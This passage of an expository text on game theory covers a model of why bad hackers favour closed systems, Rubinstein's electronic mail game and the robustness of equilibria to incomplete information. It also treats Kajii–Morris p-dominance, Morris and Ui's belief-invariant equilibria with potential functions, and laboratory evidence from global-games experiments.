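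A hacker might choose the closed system because she may face less competition there. Suppose that finding a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, *k* is 1, each hacker is equally likely to be good or bad, and all are equally skilled. A bad hacker is then willing to choose the closed system if it raises her chance of being first by at least 10 percentage points, while a good hacker needs at least 50. In the symmetric equilibrium, good hackers always choose the open system, and bad ones choose the closed system 80 per cent of the time.

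| First to find the flaw | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| A good hacker | 70% | 0% |
| A bad hacker | 14% | 64% |
| Nobody | 16% | 36% |

Secrecy makes it more likely that nobody finds the flaw, but it drives away the hackers who would have reported it. The 80 per cent figure depends on beliefs. If a hacker is bad with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, bad hackers face less competition from one another and always choose the closed system.

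Park and Park prove that, whenever a flaw is worth at least 2*k* to bad hackers, a breached closed system is more likely than a breached open one to have been breached by a bad hacker. If the cost is high enough, secrecy protects the closed system. With *k* = 6 in the example, even a bad hacker would rather compete for the open system, so nobody attacks the closed one.

Their larger models have many systems and a large, uncertain number of hackers, whose rewards vary. Bad hackers tend to gain more than good ones from finding a flaw, especially at the top of the range, though some good hackers may gain more than some bad ones. With enough hackers, a good hacker is then more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be. Competition for the open systems pushes the most motivated hackers towards the closed ones, and bad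 hackers make up a larger share of those hackers than of all hackers.

These results assume that good and bad hackers are equally skilled, and that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost. Park and Park show that the results need not hold if every hacker faces even a small cost, though they expect open systems to be safer in practice. They also have no data on real systems, since nobody can observe how often hackers would have broken into a closed system if it had been open.

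## Coordination games undone by small doubts about types

In the follow-or-deviate game, "both follow" is an equilibrium under every prior as long as no party's gain *T* from deviating alone exceeds 4. But even a tiny chance of a type above 4 can make everyone deviate. The argument comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game.

### The electronic mail game

Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. They want to choose A together in one state of the world (the A state) and B together in the other (the B state). A player who chooses B alone takes a loss in either state.

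| | A state | B state |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 2 each |
| They choose differently | 0 for A, −4 for B | 0 for A, −4 for B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the A state a probability of 0.51. Only Lizzi learns the state. In the B state, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which confirms it, then Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has, say, a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent, and this number is her type.

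If the state were common knowledge, meaning that both knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on without end, they could earn 2 in either state. Suppose that Lizzi chooses A in the A state, as she safely can. The rest follows step by step:

1. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either it is the A state (probability 0.51) or the first message got lost (0.49 · 0.01, or about 0.005). She is 99 per cent sure that Lizzi chooses A, so she chooses A.
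2. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows it is the B state. Either her message got lost (0.01) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.99 · 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would therefore bring Lizzi at most −1.02 on average, and choosing A brings 0, so she chooses A.
3. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she knows the state and knows that Lizzi knows it. Either her confirmation got lost, in which case Lizzi has sent one message and chooses A, or Lizzi's next message did. The odds are the same as before, and Joanna chooses A.

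The same step applies to two messages and to every larger number. Even if the computers have exchanged a hundred messages, both players choose A and earn nothing in the B state. Their average payoff over both states is 1.02, the same as if they always chose A without any messages.

More messages do not help, because a player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that her own last message was lost. More reliable computers do not help either, since that probability would still be just above one half if only one message in a million were lost. The players' beliefs can match common knowledge through any finite number of layers without changing their behaviour.

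### A type that the model left out

Now let two parties play follow-or-deviate. Both have *T* = 3.9, except that with probability 1 in 1,000 Party 1 has *T* = 6, a type the model left out. Party 1 knows its own type. If its type is 3.9, its computer reports this to Party 2's computer, and the two computers exchange confirmations, each of which gets lost with probability 1 in 1,000.

A party follows only if it thinks the other will follow with probability at least 1/(5 − *T*), which is about 0.91 when *T* is 3.9. Party 1 deviates if its type is 6. If Party 2 has received nothing, it thinks the chance that Party 1's type is 3.9 is just under one half, so it deviates. If Party 1 has type 3.9 and has received no confirmation, it thinks the chance that its message arrived is just under one half, so it deviates too. The same reasoning applies in turn to every number of messages, so neither party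 ever follows. Each gets 1 instead of 4, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 neither would gain by deviating if the other followed.

With *T* = 2, the required probability is 1/3, so a chance of just under one half is enough. Party 2 follows even if it has received nothing, and Party 1 follows unless its type is 6. Both follow 99.9 per cent of the time. The dividing line is *T* = 3, where the required probability is exactly one half.

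The same device can also rule out deviating. Suppose the excluded type is an honest party that always follows, like those in Ong and colleagues' protocol for sharing secrets. A party that has received nothing then thinks the other will follow with probability just over one half. With *T* = 2 it has to follow, the reasoning extends as before, and "both deviate" is no longer an equilibrium. With *T* = 3.9 that probability is too low to make it follow, so "both deviate" remains an equilibrium.

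The unlimited exchange of confirmations makes following impossible. The small probability of the excluded type would not do so by itself. If the parties exchanged no messages, Party 2 would be 99.9 per cent sure that Party 1's type was 3.9, and both could follow. They could do so even if the chance of type 6 were 9 per cent. A single message without confirmations would also work. Party 1 would be 99.9 per cent sure that the message had arrived, Party 2 would follow if it had received the message, and both would follow 99.8 per cent of the time.

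### Robustness to incomplete information

An analyst who writes down a game with known payoffs rarely knows what small doubts the players have, or what they have heard about one another's doubts. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995; journal version 1997), Kajii and Morris ask which equilibria survive all such doubts.

They call a Bayesian game an ε-elaboration of the original game if it has the same players and actions and if, with probability 1 − ε, every player knows that its payoffs are those of the original game. With the remaining probability ε, payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium is robust if every ε-elaboration with a small enough ε has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium that leads to nearly the same behaviour. Formally, let μ(*a*) be the probability of the action combination *a* in the original equilibrium. Then for every δ > 0 there must be an $\bar\varepsilon>0$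 such that every elaboration with $\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon$ has an equilibrium with probabilities ν(*a*) for which

$$\max_a|\mu(a)-\nu(a)|\le\delta.$$

An equilibrium must survive every elaboration, so one information structure in which it fails is enough to disqualify it. When *T* is 3.9, "both follow" fails under the exchange of confirmations.

To show that an equilibrium is robust, one would have to check every possible information structure. Kajii and Morris found a condition that makes this unnecessary. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant, for a list of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, if each player's action is a best response whenever the player gives probability at least $p_i$ to the others' playing their parts. In follow-or-deviate, "both follow" is *p*-dominant with $p_i=1/(5-T_i)$. A *p*-dominant equilibrium is robust if

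$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n<1.$$

With *T* = 2 for both parties, the sum is 2/3, and with *T* = 3.9 it is about 1.8.

To see why the sum matters, suppose someone designs the information so that deviation spreads as far as possible. The situations are numbered as in the mail game, and situation 0, which has probability ε, is the one with the excluded type. A party that cannot tell situation 0 from situation 1 deviates only if it gives situation 1 a probability below *p*, so situation 1 can be at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as situation 0. The same limit applies to each later situation relative to the one before it.

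With *T* = 2 the factor is 1/2, so deviation can spread to situations with a total probability of at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots\right)=2\varepsilon.$$

With *T* = 3.9 the factor is 10, so each situation can be more likely than the last, and the chain can cover everything. If the parties have different types, the probabilities shrink over every two steps when the product of the two factors is below 1, which is equivalent to $p_1+p_2<1$.

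Kajii and Morris prove a general version of this limit, which they call the critical path result. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, gives a short derivation of robustness from it. Every ε-elaboration has an equilibrium in which the players choose the *p*-dominant actions with probability at least

$$1-\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\min_i p_i}{1-\sum_i p_i}.$$

The next table applies the formula to follow-or-deviate.

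| Types of the two parties | Confidence each needs | Sum | Both can follow with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 − 2ε |
| 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.95 | 1 − 11ε |
| 2 and 3.4 | 0.33 and 0.63 | 0.96 | 1 − 16ε |
| 3.9 and 3.9 | 0.91 and 0.91 | 1.82 | no guarantee |

In the third row, a party with *T* = 3.4 would stop following if its partner had the same *T*, but a partner with *T* = 2 keeps the deviation from spreading. The condition is stricter with more parties. If *n* parties must all follow for anyone to get 4, each needs a *p* below 1/*n*, so *T* must be below 5 − *n*. That limit is 2 for three parties and 1 for four.

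Kajii and Morris show that, apart from borderline cases, a game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, the robust one is the one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call risk-dominant. When both players have the same payoffs, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. "Both follow" always gives both parties a higher payoff than "both deviate", but it is risk-dominant only when *T* is below 3.

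Larger games may have no robust equilibrium. In Kajii and Morris's example, each of three players can play safe and get 1/4, or show one side of a coin. A player who shows a coin wins 1 if it differs from a particular neighbour's coin, loses 1 if it matches, and gets 0 if that neighbour plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and it is not robust even though any player who departs from it alone does strictly worse.

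Now suppose there is a tiny chance that one or two players always show a particular side, and that each player cannot tell three neighbouring situations apart. Each player in turn thinks its neighbour will show a particular side with probability at least 2/3, and any probability above 5/8 makes it show the opposite side, so nobody ever plays safe. The players do better this way, with an average payoff close to 1/3.

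### How this differs from holding under every prior

The every-prior theorem and Kajii and Morris's definition both protect an equilibrium against doubts about types, but against different doubts.

| | Equilibrium under every prior | Robust equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Types allowed | only those in the model | any, including excluded ones |
| Probability of the troublesome types | any | at most a small ε |
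| "Both follow" requires | *T* of at most 4 | *T* below 3 |

Neither property implies the other. With *T* = 3.9, "both follow" passes the first test but fails the second. With *T* = 2 as the usual type and 6 as a possible one, following still works for type 2 when type 6 is very rare, but not when the probability of type 6 is above 2/3.

A designer who can keep types somewhat below 3 gets both kinds of protection. Suppose *T* can be anything up to 2.9, under any common prior, and types outside that range have total probability ε. The critical path result still gives an equilibrium in which both parties follow with probability at least 1 − 11ε.

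The result needs a common prior, while the every-prior theorem allows players' beliefs to contradict one another. In an example by Kajii and Morris, the two players disagree about which situations in the chain are likely. A player who cannot tell two neighbouring situations apart is almost certain of being in the one closer to the excluded type. In follow-or-deviate, each party is then nearly sure that the other has just decided to deviate, so deviation spreads through the whole chain even if *T* = 2.

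The easiest way to describe how deviation spreads is with common *p*-belief, an idea due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it probability at least *p*, everyone gives probability at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on. In the mail version of follow-or-deviate, whenever both parties have their usual types, it is common 1/3-belief that they do. It is never common 0.91-belief, which parties with *T* = 3.9 would need.

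An event is approximate common knowledge if it is common *p*-belief for a *p* close to 1. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) shows that two models of what players know lead to similar equilibrium outcomes in all games if, with high probability, it is approximate common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close. No looser condition guarantees this. Requiring approximate common knowledge, and not just close beliefs, matters only when the number of types is unlimited and the players' types are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. Kajii and Morris likewise show that every equilibrium in which players would strictly lose by deviating is robust if the elaborations have a limited number of situations or independent signals, which is why a single message was harmless.

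### When only correlated actions are robust

Kajii and Morris start from a game whose payoffs everyone knows. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) starts from a Bayesian game and assumes that the analyst knows the players' beliefs only approximately and doesn't know whether the players have seen correlated signals.

In the motivating example, two players each choose α or β without knowing which of two equally likely states holds. In state 1 both get 1 if they choose the same action, and in state 2 both get 1 if they choose different ones. Otherwise they get 0. Each pair of actions gives both players 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so every strategy profile is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1/2 for each player.

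Morris and Ui then add a third state with a tiny probability ε, in which α is dominant for Player 1 and Player 2 wants to choose the opposite action. A number *n* is 0 in this third state, odd in state 1, and even and above 0 in state 2. Each number is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. As in the mail game, Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Player 2 can't tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. Except for Player 1 when *n* is 0, each player therefore thinks the lower of the two possible numbers is slightly more likely and chooses the action that is best at that number.

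| *n* | State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | third state | α | β |
| 1 | 1 (match) | β | β |
| 2 | 2 (differ) | β | α |
| 3 | 1 (match) | α | α |
| 4 | 2 (differ) | α | β |

The pattern repeats every four numbers. In states 1 and 2 the players are always right and get 1, although each thinks the two states are almost equally likely. Each player's type alone gives almost no information about the state, but the two types together determine it, as in Manea's example of types that are only jointly correlated with the state.

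This is the only equilibrium of the enlarged game. In the original game, only an equilibrium with correlated actions can match it. No ordinary equilibrium comes close, because players without signals choose independently of each other and of the state, and therefore cannot be right more than half the time.

In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a device privately recommends an action to each player, and each does best to obey. It is belief-invariant if the recommendation doesn't tell a player anything new about the state or the other players' types. This means that the probability of recommending $a_i$ may depend on the player's own type but on nothing else:

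$$\sigma(a_i\mid t_i,t_{-i},\theta)=\sigma_i(a_i\mid t_i).$$

In the example, the device tosses a coin to choose α or β for Player 1. It recommends the same action to Player 2 in state 1 and the other action in state 2. Each player hears α half the time in both states, so the recommendation tells them nothing about the state, but the two recommended actions together always fit it. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws each player's action independently, given that player's type.

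Morris and Ui call a belief-invariant equilibrium robust if every sufficiently close game has a belief-invariant equilibrium with nearly the same outcome. The definition must allow correlation in the nearby games too, because the original game is one of them and has no ordinary equilibrium like the one in the table.

Their main result uses potential functions, which Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. A game has a potential *v* if, whenever one player changes its action, the change in its payoff is equal to the change in *v*. In symbols, each player's payoff is *v* plus a term that the player cannot affect:

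$$u_i(a,\theta)=v(a,\theta)+q_i(a_{-i},\theta).$$

If both parties in follow-or-deviate have the same *T*, the potential is 4 − *T* when both follow, 1 when both deviate and 0 otherwise. When a party switches from following to deviating against a follower, its payoff and the potential both change by *T* − 4. "Both follow" has the higher potential exactly when *T* is below 3.

Morris and Ui prove that the belief-invariant equilibria with the highest expected potential form a robust set, so if there is only one, it is robust. In any nearby game, the players with their usual payoffs can use the rule that maximises the expected potential, given what the rare other types do. No player has a reason to depart from this rule, because any gain from departing would match a gain in the potential. This rule gives at least as high an expected potential as copying the best rule from the original game,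 and the value of copying approaches the original maximum as the other types become rarer. If only one rule reaches that maximum, behaviour in the nearby games has to approach it. In the motivating example, the potential is the players' shared payoff, and only the coin device achieves its highest possible value of 1.

Follow-or-deviate doesn't need such a device. It is supermodular, which means that one party's following makes following more attractive to the other. In a supermodular game with a potential, if a rule with randomised recommendations maximises the potential, so do the rule that always picks each type's highest recommended action and the rule that always picks the lowest. Both of these rules are ordinary equilibria. If only one ordinary equilibrium maximises the potential, the two rules must be the same, and that equilibrium is robust.

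Morris and Ui apply this to an investment game. In state *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, investing together pays each player $r^{n+1}$, investing alone pays $r^{n+1}-1$, and not investing pays 0. Each state is 1 − *p* times as likely as the one before, and players confuse neighbouring states as in the mail game. It is an equilibrium for everyone to invest, and also for nobody to invest.

With *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the expected potential is 0.47 if both players always invest and 0.53 if neither ever does. It is highest, at 0.71, if both invest in states 0 to 5, one invests in state 6 and neither invests after that. This is therefore the robust equilibrium. It agrees with risk dominance except in state 6, since $0.9^{n+1}$ is above one half in states $n \le 5$ and below it in later states.

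### What people do in the laboratory

The investment game resembles the "global games" that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, in which each player sees the payoffs with a little private noise. In follow-or-deviate, suppose both parties have the same *T*, and each sees it with a small error. A party that sees a value slightly below 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other saw a higher one. If parties that see more than 4 deviate, this party deviates too, then so does one that sees slightly less, and so on down to 3. In Carlsson and van Damme's games, a similar process also works upwards from the other end, leaving only the risk-dominant action. These games would have several equilibria if the payoffs were common knowledge, so experimenters can test whether small private doubts change behaviour.

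In most experiments, small doubts about types change behaviour very little. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) used a game modelled on speculative currency attacks to compare sessions in which all subjects saw the payoffs with sessions in which each saw a private signal. In both, subjects chose one action below a threshold and the other above it. With common information, the thresholds moved away from the global-game prediction towards the equilibrium with higher payoffs. They were closer to the prediction with private information, but the difference was small.

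In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) gave subjects noisy signals of the payoffs in two games. In the baseline game, play converged to the risk-dominant outcome once subjects had enough experience. In the other game, some sessions had not converged after 50 rounds. Cabrales and colleagues also ran both games with known payoffs and found similar results, which suggests that risk dominance affects choices even when players have no private doubts about payoffs.

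Other subjects came closer to the outcome with the highest payoffs. In one experiment, groups of eight chose between a safe action and a risky one in each of 100 rounds. The risky action paid 500 if everyone else chose it and 100 if nobody else did. The safe action paid an amount that changed every round. With private signals, theory predicts that subjects will take the risk only when the safe payment is below 300, but the group earns the most if they take it whenever the safe payment is below 500.

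Individual thresholds ranged from 289 to 511 with private signals and from 344 to 504 when everyone saw the safe payment. The most common exact rule, which 19 per cent of subjects used, was to take the risk whenever the safe payment was below 500. In follow-or-deviate terms, these subjects would follow at values of *T* close to 4, well above the theoretical limit of 3.

People may not reason far enough for doubts to spread. In the mail game, a player whose computer has sent ten messages needs more than twenty steps of reasoning to conclude that she should choose A. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson modified the game in 2001 so that players choose whether to send messages, or have to pay for communication. They predicted that players would then act on the messages. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several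 versions and found little support for this prediction, and in some cases the opposite. It is therefore not clear that confirmations become more useful when people control them.

Subjects in the experiment with the safe payment described a simpler process than the one in the theory. Most began with a hopeful guess instead of calculating an equilibrium. In the groups that ended with low thresholds, many members had been cautious from the start, and the others lowered their thresholds after losing money by taking the risk when the cautious members did not.
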